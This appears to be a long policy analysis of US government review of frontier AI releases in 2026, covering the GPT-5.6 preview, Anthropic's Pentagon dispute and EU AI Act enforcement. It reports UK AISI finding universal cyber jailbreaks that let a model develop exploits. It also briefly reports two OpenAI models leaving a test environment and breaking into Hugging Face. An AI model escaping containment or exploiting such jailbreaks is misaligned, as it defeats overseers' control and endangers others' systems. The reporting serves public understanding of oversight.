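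Distrust probably affected how the government acted more than whether it acted. Officials believed Anthropic had expanded its partner list without proper approval and then dismissed Amazon's warning, so they had little patience left when Amodei asked for more time on 12 June. They might have given a company they trusted a few days to test the jailbreak, and those tests might have made the order unnecessary.

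## How did a voluntary federal review come to delay releases?

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump ordered federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary review of the most capable AI models. The agencies were still designing it in late June, when officials asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared. OpenAI agreed and released the model to the public 13 days later than planned. Trump's order did not require this delay, but OpenAI accepted it as the best route to a full release, two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market.

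### What Trump ordered

Officials disagreed for weeks about how strict the review should be. In late April the White House briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was close to that milder plan.

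Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, first required the agencies to create a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set a threshold. The NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then decides whether a model passes the threshold and so becomes a covered frontier model.

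Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. But because of that secrecy, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered and has to ask.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. In the same order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. So the aim was partly to get strong models to defenders early, as well as to keep them from attackers.

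Section 3 of the order ends with the clause stating that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the release of GPT-5.6 describes the order as barring mandatory licensing, but that is too strong, because the clause only limits how people may read section 3. It doesn't stop an agency from using a power it already has, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Lutnick could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer can't sue just because officials ignored the licensing clause.

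Two essays in Just Security criticised the order from opposite directions within a week. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that Trump had laid the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Heath's objection soon looked more urgent, because by the end of June, before the framework existed, officials had restricted models from two developers.

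### When do the 30 days end?

Under the order, the 30-day period of government access ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which normally happens before the public release. The Congressional Research Service describes this correctly, but news reports often misread the period as the last month before the public gets a model. For example, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) refers to government access for up to 30 days before release, and Roytburg and Nolan refer to 30 days before "broader release".

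The difference can add weeks to the delay. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March and the government uses all 30 days. Trusted partners get the model on 31 March. If their head start is two weeks, the public gets it on 14 April, 44 days after the government did. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start, so the total delay has no limit either.

But 30 days is a maximum, and a review needn't delay a launch at all if the developer hands over the model early enough for officials to test it while the developer finishes its own safety tests. In August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to public release as possible. Testers learn more from a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix what they find.

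### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June, and had shown officials what the model could do. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The administration then asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

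A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support this comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get towards a working cyberattack, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 74.2% and Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 partners, some of which could use the model through Amazon's cloud platform. OpenAI expected to add more the following week. It told Fortune that it sent officials names and they gave feedback. That sounds milder than Altman's message to staff, first reported by The Information, that the government was approving access customer by customer. But OpenAI also said that customers had to be cleared first, so officials could presumably keep a customer out by objecting.

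Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI was launching a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His statement is better evidence of a delay than anything known about the voluntary commitments or CAISI's testing agreements, because it shows what OpenAI would otherwise have done. OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

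OpenAI might have waited for some of those 13 days even without the government's request. In its preview post, OpenAI said it limited access to a small group of partners because the government asked, but it also gave its own reason for a "phased release", which was that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. It had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the full launch.

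On the first day of the preview, OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step towards general release within weeks. In the earlier bargaining model, OpenAI accepted a short delay in exchange for a lower risk of an order.

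### What happened during the 13 days

CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman dealt with Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross. Quartz reported that federal reviewers raised concerns and that OpenAI resolved them. Altman said the company had made "many changes" but didn't specify any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*), though he had an obvious reason to be polite about officials who would review OpenAI's next model.

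It's hard to tell which changes came from officials. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier OpenAI models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that this would hinder some harmless work. Four private testing organisations had been attacking the model since 3 June, three weeks before the request, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before the public launch. So it would probably have made many of the improvements without White House pressure.

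Jailbreaks were still a problem when OpenAI released the model. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

The government nevertheless let GPT-5.6 launch, four weeks after it had forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow. Two differences between the cases might justify some of the difference in treatment. UK AISI knew much more about OpenAI's safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI was also fixing flaws before the public had the model, so officials could get repairs without withdrawing it. Still, if a jailbreak were enough to stop a release, GPT-5.6 should have had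 at least as much trouble as Fable 5. OpenAI's cooperation probably also mattered.

OpenAI was also discussing a possible government stake in the company. Altman disputed the details of reports that it had offered 5%, but confirmed on launch day that talks were continuing. There is no evidence that the talks affected the review. But if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would profit from the company's products while its officials decided how long to delay them, and the same officials would review OpenAI's competitors.

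### What the order provides and what officials asked for

Quartz concluded that the restricted launch went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order. It did so most clearly on public release, for which the order sets no conditions. The choice of partners was closer to the order, which describes developers and officials choosing them together.

| | Under Executive Order 14409 | In the GPT-5.6 case |
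|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those that the NSA's director places above a classified cyber threshold | A model that officials considered "Mythos-like", before the threshold was due |
| Government testing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Continued while partners were already using it |
| Choice of partners | Developer and government work together | OpenAI proposed customers and the government cleared them |
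| Public release | No date or condition | After further testing and meetings with officials |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty | No stated penalty, but Anthropic had received an order two weeks earlier |

Officials also involved more agencies than the order required. The order gives the NSA's director the final decision only on whether a model is covered, and it gives no agency a veto over a launch. But Lutnick wanted all the relevant agencies to approve GPT-5.6. In the same week, several agencies had decided that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree, according to Axios' *Scoop* on Anthropic's negotiations. A release that needs every agency's approval has to wait for the slowest or most cautious one.

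Officials and OpenAI disagreed about what to call the result. After the review, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official is legally correct about permission, but the claim about timing is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of the launch he had planned.

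### The framework that few people can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also took part in the meetings, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft. But the White House published no list of participants, and a company that attended a briefing may not have agreed to submit its models.

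Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). The framework apparently defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition seems broader than the order's, which concerns only cyber capabilities. Officials had already looked beyond cyber in June, when GPT-5.6's biology capabilities were part of what drew their attention.

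During the 30-day review, the framework limits which employees can use the model and requires it to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it. These rules protect the model from theft while the government has access, as the order had asked. If they also apply to the developer's own staff, a month without the new model could slow the company's research as well as its sales. OpenAI reported that during internal testing of GPT-5.6, average daily use of AI output per active researcher was more than double the highest level it had seen with the previous model.

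The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This is a large gap, since nobody can recall an open model once it is out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing, though Axios did not report that he influenced the exclusion. A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

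Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the framework involved national security and would keep changing. A White House official was less specific, telling Axios that officials won't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons for keeping the benchmark secret but saw none for hiding "how the program works". This seems right. A developer can't train a model to evade a timetable or an appeal procedure, so publishing those parts would reveal little of use to an attacker.

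Secrecy can also undermine a voluntary programme. Industry sources told Semafor that companies that weren't briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. The programme will probably leave out many companies with less advanced models anyway. But a company that is catching up needs to know the rules before its model reaches the threshold, and its leading competitors have already seen them.

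Groups that usually disagree about regulation objected. According to Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. That policy, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office, had required companies to give the government their safety test results.

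On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the government under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents in this lawsuit.

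The NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Its deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme. Access to all models would go further than the order, under which developers offer access to covered models. Wider access makes some sense, because the NSA can't know which models pass its threshold without testing some that don't. But the system is voluntary, so the agency still needs each developer to agree.

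### Later releases

Much less information is public about models released after the framework was finished. The table starts in June for comparison. An entry of "Unknown" doesn't mean that the model went unreviewed.

| Model | Days of government review before launch | Known restriction | Days of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown, though the government tested its safeguards | Offline under the June order | About 18 |
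| Claude Mythos 5 | Unknown | Offline under the June order, then available to approved US institutions first | 14 until the first users regained access; unknown for other partners |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown; talks began at least 27 days before general release | About 20 partners at first, cleared by the government | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | Only a set of US organisations at first | Unknown |
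| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Unknown | Reported request to keep them from UK AISI | Apparently none for the public |
| GPT-6.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A review that runs smoothly could delay a release without the public noticing. A developer that knows officials want a model for 30 days can hand it over early and choose a launch date that allows for the wait. Altman expected something like this when he predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother". A launch with no visible interruption is therefore weak evidence that the government had stopped influencing release dates. Much better evidence would be the dates on which the developer finished the model, gave it to officials and originally planned to launch it.

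Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force he announced in October, has had no clear effect on this process. A task force could put one office in charge, so that developers would not have to satisfy several agencies separately. But on 13 October, after the announcement, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic points that the unpublished framework left open, including which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

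### Is this a licensing system?

Conner's Lawfare article calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Lee (2026) had already made that claim on 29 June, three days into the GPT-5.6 preview, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, also described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

Conner had set out the argument in more detail for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step creates one. The government sets the standard a model has to meet and influences who gets it early and when the public can have it. The order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to any developer that might refuse, on Conner's account. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous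 model, and that its action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate, but objects to giving one president this power in secret. For example, officials could let one political party's national committee use a new model before an election but not the other's. There is no evidence that they have done so, but it would be hard to find out because the framework is unpublished.

The White House replies that taking part is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. A developer that declines to submit a model breaks no law. The framework also leaves out open-weight models and probably most of the less advanced ones, so it is far from a licensing system for the whole industry.

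For GPT-5.6, the critics have the better argument. OpenAI had a launch ready and didn't want to limit it, but waited until officials were satisfied. A developer that needed a licence would have done much the same. A formal licence would have been easier in some respects, because an agency would normally have published its criteria and let a rejected company appeal. In June, both OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a settled process.

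The evidence for a lasting system is weaker. It relies heavily on one limited preview and one export-control order, both from June, when officials had no finished framework to follow. The later request about British testers shows that the White House still expected some control over early access, but it didn't visibly delay a public launch. A much better test would be a developer releasing a covered frontier model without waiting. If officials did nothing, the review would look voluntary in practice as well as in name, while a new export-control order would suggest that developers need permission after all. The GPT-5.6 case doesn't show how officials would respond, because OpenAI agreed to wait.

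## When do governments demand capabilities instead of restricting them?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models to keep them from foreign nationals. These policies are compatible, because a government that thinks a model is powerful has good reason both to want free use of it and to keep it from rivals. But officials then have to judge whether to allow the release of products that their colleagues want to buy.

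### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

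Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but didn't want a supplier to hold "veto power" over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, the Pentagon's objection was reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a company's permission during an operation. But the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the limits technically.

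On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats make little sense together as assessments of risk, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential, but both pressured the company to agree.

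Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation. Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation reaches

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might let someone sabotage or manipulate Pentagon systems. Hegseth relied on two laws, and he and Trump also made broader announcements on social media.

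| Measure | Whom it reached | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's post | Every company that does business with the military, even in its unrelated work | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers and subcontractors for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons | Lin struck it down |
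| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

Under Hegseth's post, a company that made boots for the army could not have used Claude to run its website. The formal designations are narrower. According to MeriTalk, the one still in effect stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

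A developer can lose customers that a designation doesn't legally cover. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely may be easier for a contractor than proving that nobody used Claude on a defence project. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures.

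Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Ending only the Pentagon's own agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The estimated loss was therefore at least ten times the contract's value, although the estimate comes from Anthropic's own court evidence and includes measures that Lin later blocked. In the earlier bargaining model, a designation raises F, the lasting damage a company suffers if it refuses.

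Competition between developers strengthens this leverage. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Officials would have found it much harder to exclude Anthropic if it had been the only company that could do the work.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the 2018 law, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction in California against Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Krumins and Ligon, the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of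 courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. By May, Anthropic could not take new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time Lin made her final ruling on 27 August, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining concern was a lack of trust, which officials had blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond first, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

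A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

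The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers attempts to "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sides with Henderson, though CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

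The laws' wording partly explains why the courts ruled differently. Section 3252 is about an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which is harder to apply to an American company in a contract dispute. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted. Lin's conclusion fits the officials' words better, since Hegseth in his post and Michael in his memo both complained about Anthropic's public statements.

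The majority was right that the military has good reason to avoid software that might refuse a lawful order. The military could have done so by not buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in May. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly, but that urgency is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's decision to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In early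 December the § 4713 designation still appeared to be in force, while Lin's ruling blocked the other measures.

### How the government used restricted models

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, other officials wanted its newest model. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos Preview before offering it to anyone outside the company. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from about that time, cited by Lin, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for its use by other agencies.

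The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while the department as a whole was treating the company as a security risk. The six-month phase-out could explain why staff kept using older Claude models, but it doesn't easily explain why the NSA would adopt a new one.

The June export order also affected the NSA's use of Mythos 5, and there is no public evidence that the agency kept access after Anthropic switched the model off. The NSA may have regained access on 26 June, along with the first approved US institutions.

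Officials have not published a ranking of who should get restricted models first. Trump's executive order named several kinds of organisation to help but didn't put them in order. The Commerce Department's June list put some US institutions ahead of everyone else but gave no known criteria. Agencies with an obvious need did not always get early access either. Nextgov describes the rollout of Mythos across the government as rocky, including for an important cybersecurity agency.

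Government staff sometimes get a new model later than the public. On 4 August, almost four weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the models had become available through a version of ChatGPT cleared for federal use.

### Can a customer judge a release impartially?

A government that wants to use a model has reasons to judge it too harshly or too leniently. An intelligence agency that uses a model to find flaws in foreign computer systems could gain from delaying its public release, because others could use the same model to repair some of the flaws. An agency that needs the developer's help may overlook a problem to keep the relationship friendly. Officials could also use a review to get better contract terms, for example by approving a release sooner if the developer drops a limit on military use.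 There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, but secret reviews would make it hard to detect.

The NSA has the clearest conflict of interest, since it uses frontier models and its director decides which ones count as covered frontier models. The Pentagon had a different one in June, when it was fighting Fable 5's maker in court and its agreement was reportedly needed before the model could return.

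In the February dispute, the same person negotiated with Anthropic and assessed its risk. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. But the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had spent three months negotiating with Amodei. He listed Anthropic's conduct in those negotiations as a reason for the higher risk. Lin noted that the department conceded it had made procedural errors.

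The NSA could keep testing models even if the government better separated buying them from reviewing them. Its staff know about threats that civilian testers can't see, and agencies that use a model every day learn a lot about its weaknesses. The NSA could give its evidence to a separate office that buys no AI models and decides by criteria set in advance. Officials negotiating a contract with a developer could stay out of the review, and the reviewers could record any contact with them. A developer could appeal to someone outside both groups. The reviewing office would also need some protection from the White House, which can otherwise pressure both buyers and reviewers.

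### Did the Pentagon dispute lead to the June order?

Just Security noted that after the June export order, some observers suspected the government was targeting Anthropic because of the February designation. The timing lends some support to this suspicion. On 4 June, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the government's decision on reconsidering the designation, which stayed in force, and the export order came eight days later. In both disputes, officials set a short deadline, Amodei refused, and the government imposed a penalty much broader than the danger it had described.

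Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon can't explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon. The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but that may have been because OpenAI agreed to wait and hadn't yet launched its model, not because it had better relations with the Pentagon.

Events after the order also don't fit the idea that officials used it to win the Pentagon dispute. The published settlement included no concession on military use, and six days after the controls ended, Anthropic filed another brief against the Pentagon. If officials wanted the company to drop its lawsuit or its two limits, they gave up their strongest leverage without getting either.

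The NSA's loss of access is weaker evidence that officials weren't trying to punish the company, because the administration was sometimes willing to accept such losses. In February, Hegseth had excluded a supplier whose model he credited with "exquisite capabilities".

Lin's finding of retaliation doesn't show that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic caused the Commerce Department's order, because it concerned different officials and relied on what those officials had written about the company. No published document links the order to the dispute. Messages between the two departments from before 12 June would be much better evidence. Based on the public evidence, the dispute probably didn't cause the order, though it may have added to officials' distrust of Anthropic.

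## How do the European Union and China set conditions on release?

The European Union and China both have laws on releasing AI models, but neither licenses frontier models in the ordinary sense. A developer can launch a model in the EU without approval, though the European Commission can later restrict or recall it. China reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the Chinese public. The review mostly covers what a chatbot writes, and developers have often published the underlying model's weights separately.

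### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for developers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. A model is presumed to belong in the stricter group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold, and training it on two trillion more tokens would exceed it.

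The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about a third of the computing power set as the threshold, yet it performed comparably to the best models of its time. The Commission can therefore put a model below the threshold in the stricter group, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

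The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model. They must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), and require changes (Article 93), as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Those changes can include taking the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover.

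The Act also allows bargaining. Before requiring a change, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. American officials also got promises from Anthropic in June 2026, but no statute set out what they could ask for.

The EU's AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time.

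### How Brussels has used its powers

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

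Those incidents involved OpenAI's agents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about this from a company blog post. The Act mainly governs models that companies put on the EU market, so its power over unreleased models is less clear.

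The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

There is no public case of the AI Office restricting or recalling a model, and a recall would also hurt the EU. European companies would lose a tool their American competitors could still use, and the Commission would face a dispute with Washington. A developer may therefore consider a recall unlikely, even though the power to order one is clear. Threats of fines or demands for information are more believable, because customers would keep the product.

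### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The AI Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which some campaigners considered privileged access. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter is specifically for systemic-risk models.

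The drafters narrowed the risks that every developer of such a model must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made assessing it optional. The final code requires developers to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

The first draft asked for outside testing only "as appropriate". The final version commits developers to bringing in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable because few people can do this work, but a developer could also qualify for it by starting its search late.

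A developer that signs must also give the AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on sale. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the developer acts in good faith and provides an interim report. That is usually three weeks, close to Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full report goes to the AI Office, not the public, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before launching.

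The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three of China's main developers of open-weight models.

Meta refused to sign the EU AI Act's code of practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta could have signed only some chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), so its objection probably covered more than one subject.

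A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. Meta, which refused, has to show in some other way that it complies, while signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The code gives developers a stronger reason to cooperate than the White House commitments of 2023 did, because it is backed by an existing law.

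### Products that reached Europe late

Technology companies often blame European regulation for late launches, but the best-known cases involved other laws.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Reason | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Offline in Italy for four weeks in 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator objected to OpenAI's use of personal data | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the US | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information | Data protection |
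| Meta's Llama models that handle images | From 2024, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation | Mainly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Apple objected to duties to work with rivals' products | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, almost 12 weeks after the US | OpenAI did not blame a specific law | Unclear |

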